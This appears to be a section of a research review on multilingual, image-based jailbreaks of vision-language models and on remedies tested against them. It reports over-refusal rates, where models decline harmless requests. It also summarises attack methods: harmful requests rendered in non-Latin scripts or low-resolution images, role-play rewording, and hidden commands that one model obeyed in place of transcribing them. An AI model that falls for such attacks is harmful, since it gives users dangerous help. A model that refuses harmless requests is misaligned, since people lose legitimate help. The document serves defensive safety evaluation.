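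Two judges can roughly agree on how many replies are harmful but disagree on how many make sense. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the same model's replies to 315 typed prompts in each language. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 129 replies unsafe and 94 invalid, while Claude labelled 133 unsafe and 71 invalid. If we count the remaining safe replies as refusals, the share of requests the model understood (r) is at least 70% by GPT-4o's labels and at least 77% by Claude's. In English, neither judge labelled any reply invalid.

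In some studies, the judge doesn't separate refusals from incoherent answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) has its judges count incoherent answers as safe, as Malik and colleagues did, and reports about 94% agreement between the judges and people. That agreement supports the paper's harmful-answer rates but doesn't show that the safe replies were refusals.

Tests of judges on tasks other than safety also find differences between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks covering 25 languages. They used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among multiple raters, to check whether each judge gave the same verdict on the same content in different languages. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly low in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved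 consistency. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found values between 0.20 and 0.55 for an untuned judge on six other datasets.

A kappa of 0.3 may overstate the problem. Fu and Liu showed the judges only correct answers, so a good judge would almost always give the same verdict. Chance agreement would then be very high, which can make kappa low even when verdicts rarely differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one task but had a kappa of only 0.14. The accuracy figures are clearer evidence of a problem, since GPT-4o rejected about 15% of the correct answers to maths questions.

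Researchers often don't check their judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of judge models. An average over languages can also hide a language in which the judge does poorly. For example, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement of over 92% across ten languages.

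### One set of results, grouped in different ways

Shi and colleagues treat English and Chinese as high-resource and group the other eight languages together. Those eight include French, German, Spanish and Japanese, which all have plenty of text online. Aziz and colleagues count Japanese as high-resource.

Shi and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL show how much the choice matters. The image-led harmful-answer rates were:

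| Latin script | Rate | Other scripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.40% | Chinese | 43.28% |
| German | 41.02% | Japanese | 40.01% |
| French | 38.73% | Russian | 35.25% |
| Finnish | 36.08% | Arabic | 29.33% |
| Norwegian | 36.00% | | |
| Spanish | 34.04% | | |

The next table compares averages for three ways of grouping these languages and does the same for the text-led part. Each gap is the second group's rate minus the first group's.

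| Groups compared | Image-led rates | Gap (points) | Text-led rates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese; other eight | 43.8%; 36.3% | −7.5 | 62.0%; 66.6% | +4.6 |
| Latin; non-Latin | 38.4%; 37.0% | −1.4 | 66.4%; 64.6% | −1.8 |
| Latin; non-Latin except Chinese | 38.4%; 34.9% | −3.5 | 66.4%; 65.0% | −1.4 |

When the harm is in the typed text, the model gives more harmful answers in other languages than in English and Chinese under the first grouping. Under the second, it gives slightly fewer in non-Latin scripts than in Latin ones. Both summaries are correct and use the same ten numbers, but they compare different sets of languages.

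The small gap between Latin and non-Latin scripts doesn't show that script is unimportant, because the non-Latin group combines Chinese, which models tend to read well, with Arabic, which many read badly. The image-led rates for Chinese and Arabic are 14 points apart, ten times the gap between the two script groups. Leaving out Chinese more than doubles the gap between the groups.

One language can also account for much of a group difference. Finnish had the highest text-led rate of the ten languages, at 77.2%. Excluding it reduces the gap between the English-Chinese group and the other languages from 4.6 points to 3.1.

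Readers could try other groupings if they had separate rates for each language, but Shi and colleagues published these for both parts of the benchmark only for this model. Even such rates for every model would not isolate the effect of script, because the languages also differ in how much training data they have. Comparing one language in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters, would isolate it better.

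### A test that separates reading from refusing

A better test of Hindi, for example, would present each request in four forms: typed English, English in an image, typed Hindi and Hindi in an image. Native speakers would write or review every Hindi request and check every image. The typed requests would include a blank image so that the presence of an image doesn't affect the comparison.

The researchers would then check, in separate conversations, whether the model can transcribe each image and whether it understands the text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with English commands hidden in documents in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, measuring whether a model could report a command, identify the requested action and carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out only 38% of one kind of command in images and 58% of another, but it reported and identified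 over 90% of both, so a low rate of carrying out commands didn't mean that it couldn't read them.

A failed transcription also doesn't prove that the model couldn't read the text. When Liu, Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out 90 typed commands that told it to replace its answer, it obeyed 89 of them instead of copying them. A model might also refuse to copy out a harmful request. The test should therefore include harmless text of the same length, script and layout, and a multiple-choice question about what each image asks for. With four options, and assuming the model always answers correctly when it can read the text, the earlier correction for guessing would turn a score of 70% into an r of about 60%.

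Native speakers would label a sample of replies from every condition as harmful, refusing or off target. The harmless requests would show whether the model refuses because of the text's meaning or only its appearance. Together, these measures would distinguish four kinds of behaviour.

| Understands the text | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
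| Usually | Usually | Rarely | Refusal carries over |
| Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Refusal fails |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The model can't read the text |
| Rarely | Usually | Usually | The model refuses without understanding |

Shi and colleagues included harmless questions in all ten languages, paired with matching generated pictures. The models refused an average of 1.9% of these questions in English and Chinese and 2.8% in the other languages, so they weren't refusing everything. But these rates don't show how the models would treat harmless requests written inside an image.

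The test would also need enough requests to show whether image and language together weaken refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model refuses 95% of typed English requests, 90% of rendered English ones, 85% of typed Hindi ones and 60% of rendered Hindi ones. Adding the separate effects predicts 80% for the last condition, so the extra drop is 20 points. With 50 requests, about as many as in the Hindi flowchart study, the 95% margin of error on that drop is also about 20 points. With 300 requests it is about 8. (These margins treat the four conditions as independent samples, and using the same requests in each would probably narrow them.)

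## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work in every script?

Safety training on English image-text examples has the best evidence across scripts. In three models, it also reduced harmful answers in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. However, the test mixed phrases shown in images with wordless pictures and typed questions, and it didn't include Hindi, Bengali or Punjabi. None of the studies below reports how well a remedy works on whole requests shown in images in a non-Latin script.

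Whether a remedy works in a new script depends partly on whether it has to read text in an image. A filter on the request does, but a filter on the answer only has to read the typed text that the model produces.

### Transcribing the request and filtering it

A developer can run text recognition on every image and pass the result to a filter for typed text. Suppose the reader gets 70% of Hindi images right, and the filter flags 80% of the harmful requests that it receives correctly. Together they stop

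0.70 × 0.80 = 56%

of harmful requests. A perfect filter would raise this to 70% and a perfect reader to 80%, so better reading would help more in this example.

The 44% that get through include 14% that the filter missed and 30% that the reader couldn't read. If the assistant has trouble with the same images as the reader, it can't do much with that 30%. But if the assistant can read 95% of all the images, including every one that the reader can, it can also read 25% that were never filtered. Adding the 14% that the filter missed, 39% of harmful requests reach the assistant in a form it can use.

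A separate text-recognition tool can read an image less accurately than a vision-language model does. Song and colleagues ran one on their low-resolution English images, and it got 67.7% of the characters right. GPT-4.1 got 84.9% right on such images, and a large Qwen3-VL model got 96.5%. But in Odia, the specialised tool Surya made far fewer errors than Llama 4. A developer would need to choose the text reader separately for each script.

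### Guard models

Some guard models process images directly, so they don't need a separate transcription step. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters. It can check the user's text, an image and the assistant's reply together, and it was trained on 12 languages.

The table compares it with Meta's Llama Guard 4, using the F1 score for harmful requests:

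F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that the guard catches every harmful request and flags no harmless ones.

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (English, with images) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| MM-SafetyBench (English, with images) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| WildGuard (typed English) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| PolyGuard (typed Arabic) | 0.80 | not reported |
| PolyGuard (typed Chinese) | 0.81 | not reported |
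| PolyGuard (typed Hindi) | 0.81 | not reported |

Nemotron does almost as well on typed Hindi as on typed English, where it scores 0.85 on the same PolyGuard test. It also beats Llama Guard 4 on English images, although these are NVIDIA's own tests of its own product. But Singh and colleagues tested images and languages separately, so the scores don't show whether either guard can recognise a harmful Hindi request in a picture. (PGuard's developers did test it on Lingua-SafetyBench.)

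Nemotron's training data probably doesn't fill this gap. The team collected prompts and images in English and then translated the data into the 12 languages, so any writing in the pictures likely stayed in English.

The share of harmful requests a guard catches also depends heavily on the test. Nemotron caught 94% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual set of typed requests but 56% in another, XSafety. The 80% in the earlier example is therefore plausible, but a developer couldn't assume it.

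A guard that checks the model's reply doesn't need to read the image. Nemotron detected harmful replies about equally well across languages, with F1 scores of 0.77 in English and Arabic, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.74 in Hindi. If a guard caught three-quarters of harmful Hindi replies, it would cut Gemma-4's rate of harmful answers to Hindi flowcharts in the horizontal layout from 74% to about 19%. The replies in NVIDIA's test answered typed prompts, but a harmful reply should look much the same when the request comes from an image.

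### Asking the model to transcribe first

Song and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to transcribe the text in the image, judge whether it is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. The transcription step is meant to turn the request into typed text, which safety training covers better.

The test used 770 harmful requests, reworded as role play and shown at a resolution where the models were least safe. With the remedy, the share of requests that Qwen3-VL answered harmfully fell from about 67% to 4%. The models didn't refuse any of 300 harmless questions about documents, and they answered them more accurately than before. The main drawback was that their output roughly doubled in length.

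Those results are for English. Song and colleagues found that low resolution weakens refusal in Chinese too, but they don't appear to have tested the prompt there.

The Hindi flowchart results give some idea of which models this remedy might help. Gemma-4 gave harmful answers to only 8% of the typed steps, so an accurate transcription could make it much safer. Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 64% of the typed steps, so even a perfect transcription would do little unless the separate question about harm made the model more careful than it normally is with typed Hindi.

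A model that misreads a harmful request may judge it harmless. Qwen2.5-VL would presumably have done so when it read the Hindi word for bomb as bamboo, but its answer about bamboo was harmless too. The danger is greater when a model understands more than it can transcribe, as QVQ seemed to do with many Arabic questions, because it would judge a faulty transcription but still have the original image when it wrote its answer.

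### Other prompts

Shi and colleagues tried three simpler prompts on Lingua-SafetyBench. One is an instruction to think in English and then reply in the user's language. Another has the model check whether its own answer is harmful, and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model flags it. These two reduced harmful answers only slightly across the models.

The self-check worked best of the three, so the researchers also tried it on Gemini 3. The harmful-answer rate fell from 19.67% to 16.67% in English and Chinese, and from 25.33% to 19.71% in the other eight languages. If the check only replaced answers that Gemini flagged, it caught about 15% of the harmful answers in the first group and 22% in the second. Gemini was checking its own typed answers, so trouble reading the images can't explain why it missed the rest.

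The third prompt, which asks for a "thorough response" to the user's question, led to more harmful answers. Shi and colleagues chose it because it had generalised best in the paper that introduced it as a defence. For Qwen3-VL, it raised the harmful-answer rate by 73.5% in English and Chinese and by 52.4% in the other languages, which implies increases from about 25% to 43% and from about 33% to 50%, respectively.

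This test clearly shows that the published wording doesn't protect a model on these requests. It is a poor test of safety prompts in general, because the wording mentions neither safety nor refusal. Asking for thoroughness could also make vague replies usable, which would raise c in the earlier formula without changing how often the model refuses. Shi and colleagues describe practical help replacing both refusals and vague explanations.

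### The same requests with six remedies

*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six remedies language by language. Its requests came from Lingua-SafetyBench, and Enyi Shi led both studies. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to image-led requests.

| Remedy | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 25.0% | 38.5% | 31.3% | 45.2% |
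| Think in English | 14.7% | 19.8% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 37.7% |
| Check own answer | 12.3% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 19.0% | 34.5% |
| Describe the image in text | 13.9% | 17.5% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 36.5% |
| Steer activations | 17.5% | 20.2% | 31.7% | 28.6% | 28.2% |
| Multilingual consistency training | 6.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% | 16.3% | 28.6% |
| English-only tuning of selected neurons | 7.5% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 4.8% | 17.1% |

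The percentages are based on 252 requests per language, so a rate near 30% has a margin of error of almost 6 points. Small differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

The two training methods helped most in nearly every column. The other methods had moderate effects in this model and unpredictable effects in other models. Converting the image to a description did almost nothing for Llama 3.2 Vision. Its rates in Arabic, French, Japanese and Spanish stayed exactly the same, so the method probably rarely changed its answers.

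The self-check's effect also depended on the language and the model. In Gemma 3, it cut the English rate from 26.2% to 8.7% but the Arabic rate only from 33.3% to 28.2%. In Qwen3-VL, it helped more in Arabic than in English. Thinking in English could backfire when the typed request was openly harmful, as in Llama, where it raised the Arabic rate from 16.0% to 29.7%.

### Training on English images

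The study in the last row of the table comes closest to testing whether English image data protects a model in other scripts. For each of six languages, the researchers first listed the neurons in each layer that mattered most for harmful pictures and those that mattered most for harmful typed requests. They kept the neurons that appeared in both lists, except those that were also prominent for harmless inputs. From these, they selected the neurons that English shared with at least one of Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish.

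They then trained only those neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English examples of harmful requests with safe replies. They used no Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian or Russian data to choose the neurons or train them. The table below shows the image-led rates before and after training.

| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% → 2.0% | 21.8% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 7.5% |
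| Arabic | 33.3% → 3.2% | 24.2% → 0.8% | 31.3% → 4.8% |
| Russian | 31.0% → 3.2% | 30.2% → 6.3% | 45.2% → 17.1% |
| Finnish | 32.9% → 5.2% | 28.2% → 3.6% | 36.1% → 20.6% |
| Norwegian | 24.6% → 1.2% | 9.5% → 11.1% | 28.2% → 9.5% |

Arabic improved at least as much as the unseen languages in the Latin script, so a new script did not prevent improvement here. The only increase was for Llama in Norwegian, a difference of just four requests.

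Much of this benefit came from the English data rather than the choice of neurons. Training the selected neurons lowered Qwen's average rate over ten languages from 30.7% to 10.0%, while training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 19.3%. In all three models, training random neurons produced about half to two-thirds of the improvement from training the selected ones. Training every parameter on the English examples also helped in all three.

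The existence of these shared neurons seems to conflict with earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found almost no neurons that drive refusal of harmful pictures. When Shi, Shen and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected in Qwen, harmful answers to image-led requests rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. But they selected neurons by a much looser criterion than Li and colleagues did, starting from the top tenth in each layer. Their image-led requests also included typed questions in the same language, so some of the neurons may respond to those questions rather than to the pictures.

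The same feature limits what the Arabic result shows. Shi, Shen and colleagues don't report results for wordless pictures and rendered phrases separately. The tuned model might have become more cautious about the typed Arabic question or the photograph without getting better at recognising the Arabic words in the image. The judge only labels replies safe or unsafe, so a safe but off-target answer counts as a success.

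The evidence is better for whole requests in English. On FigStep images, the same training reduced Qwen's harmful-answer rate from 7.2% to 0.6%. Repeating the test with those requests rendered in Arabic would have shown much more clearly whether the training transfers.

### Training in other languages

Most multilingual safety training from 2025 and 2026 deals with typed text. One example is the consistency training in the first comparison, which teaches a model to respond the same way to requests that mean the same thing in different languages. It cut Qwen3-VL's Arabic image-led rate from 31.3% to 16.3%, although Arabic wasn't among the training languages. It's unclear whether the training examples included pictures, so this result doesn't establish that training on typed text alone transfers to images.

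*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce typed training examples in 60 languages. The researchers remove the harmful details from a request, translate the remaining template, and fill the gaps with harmful or harmless details that fit the local culture. They report that training on these examples improves safety in languages other than English. They also found that some requests that fail in English succeed when translated, and that the localised versions expose further safety failures.

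Developers could render harmful and harmless requests as images and train the model on both, but this can teach proper refusal only if the model can read the script. A model that can't read Gurmukhi, a script used to write Punjabi, would have no good way to tell a bomb-making request from a bread recipe, even with both kinds of text in its training set. If the set contained only harmful requests, the model could learn to refuse any image with Gurmukhi letters.

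A model therefore has to learn to read a script before its safety training in that script, or at least at the same time. Malik and colleagues recommend including multilingual data at every stage of training instead of adding translated instructions at the end. They base this on a comparison of finished models and didn't test it as a remedy. A model such as PALO could also become more dangerous if it learned to read better without matching safety training.

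### Changing the activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can strengthen refusal without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that judges from the activations whether a typed prompt is harmful. They add the refusal direction learned from ten high-resource languages when the classifier judges the prompt harmful, and otherwise remove that direction to make mistaken refusals less likely.

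The classifier learns mostly from high-resource languages. Its scores are lower in low-resource languages, so its threshold was adjusted using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each target language. The table shows refusal rates before and after the intervention.

| Language and type of prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, harmful | 23% → 57% | 86% → 97% | 39% → 54% |
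| Swahili, harmless | 9% → 10% | 1% → 4% | 1% → 1% |
| Amharic, harmful | 4% → 32% | 73% → 92% | 10% → 32% |
| Amharic, harmless | 5% → 10% | 14% → 16% | 7% → 8% |
| Sinhala, harmful | 41% → 75% | 67% → 90% | 41% → 64% |
| Sinhala, harmless | 12% → 26% | 6% → 8% | 5% → 8% |

Across six low-resource languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The method slows the models by only 1% to 2%. But Llama needed examples in the target language. When its threshold was based only on high-resource languages, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was smaller than with no intervention.

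The remaining failures differ between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. More examples might improve the threshold for Gemma but wouldn't fix most of Qwen's failures.

These tests used language models and typed prompts. For text in images, the method would probably need a new threshold, and perhaps a different one for each script. If a model can't read the script, the classifier would have no usable input.

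The steering method in the six-way comparison does use images, but its effects were inconsistent. In Gemma 3, it cut the image-led rate from 33.3% to 7.1% in Arabic, left it unchanged in English, and raised it from 32.9% to 38.1% in Finnish. Script can't explain the difference between English and Finnish, since both use the Latin alphabet.

### False refusals

A remedy that makes a model refuse more harmful requests in Hindi is useful only if the model still answers harmless ones. In Lingua-SafetyBench, false refusals varied by model and language even without a remedy.

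| Model | English and Chinese | Other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.00% | 5.25% |
| InternVL3.5 | 1.33% | 2.27% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5.67% | 6.94% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.13% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.71% | 1.23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.38% | 1.39% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.39% | 1.50% |
| Average | 1.93% | 2.82% |

Gemma 3 accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 points. These requests were typed, so the rates are weak evidence of how models respond to harmless text in images.

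The English-only neuron tuning made Gemma refuse more harmless questions about pictures (20 of 218, up from 4), but not Qwen (14, down from 15). Shi, Shen and colleagues don't break these refusals down by language. The tuned Gemma gave harmful answers to only 3.2% of image-led Arabic requests, but some of that improvement could come from refusing Arabic requests more often in general.

Averages can also hide a language where false refusals are common. In Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues' intervention raised Qwen's refusal rate from 43.5% to 87.2% on harmful prompts and from 39.8% to 48.6% on harmless ones.

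Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most images are harmless. Nemotron wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of harmless images across three tests, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.6%. Nemotron wrongly flagged documents most often, perhaps because they resemble private records. If an assistant received 1,000 images of text, 10 of them containing harmful requests, a filter that catches 56% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of harmless images would stop about 6 harmful requests and block about 30 harmless images. If the filter read Hindi less well than English, Hindi speakers could get less protection and more mistaken refusals.
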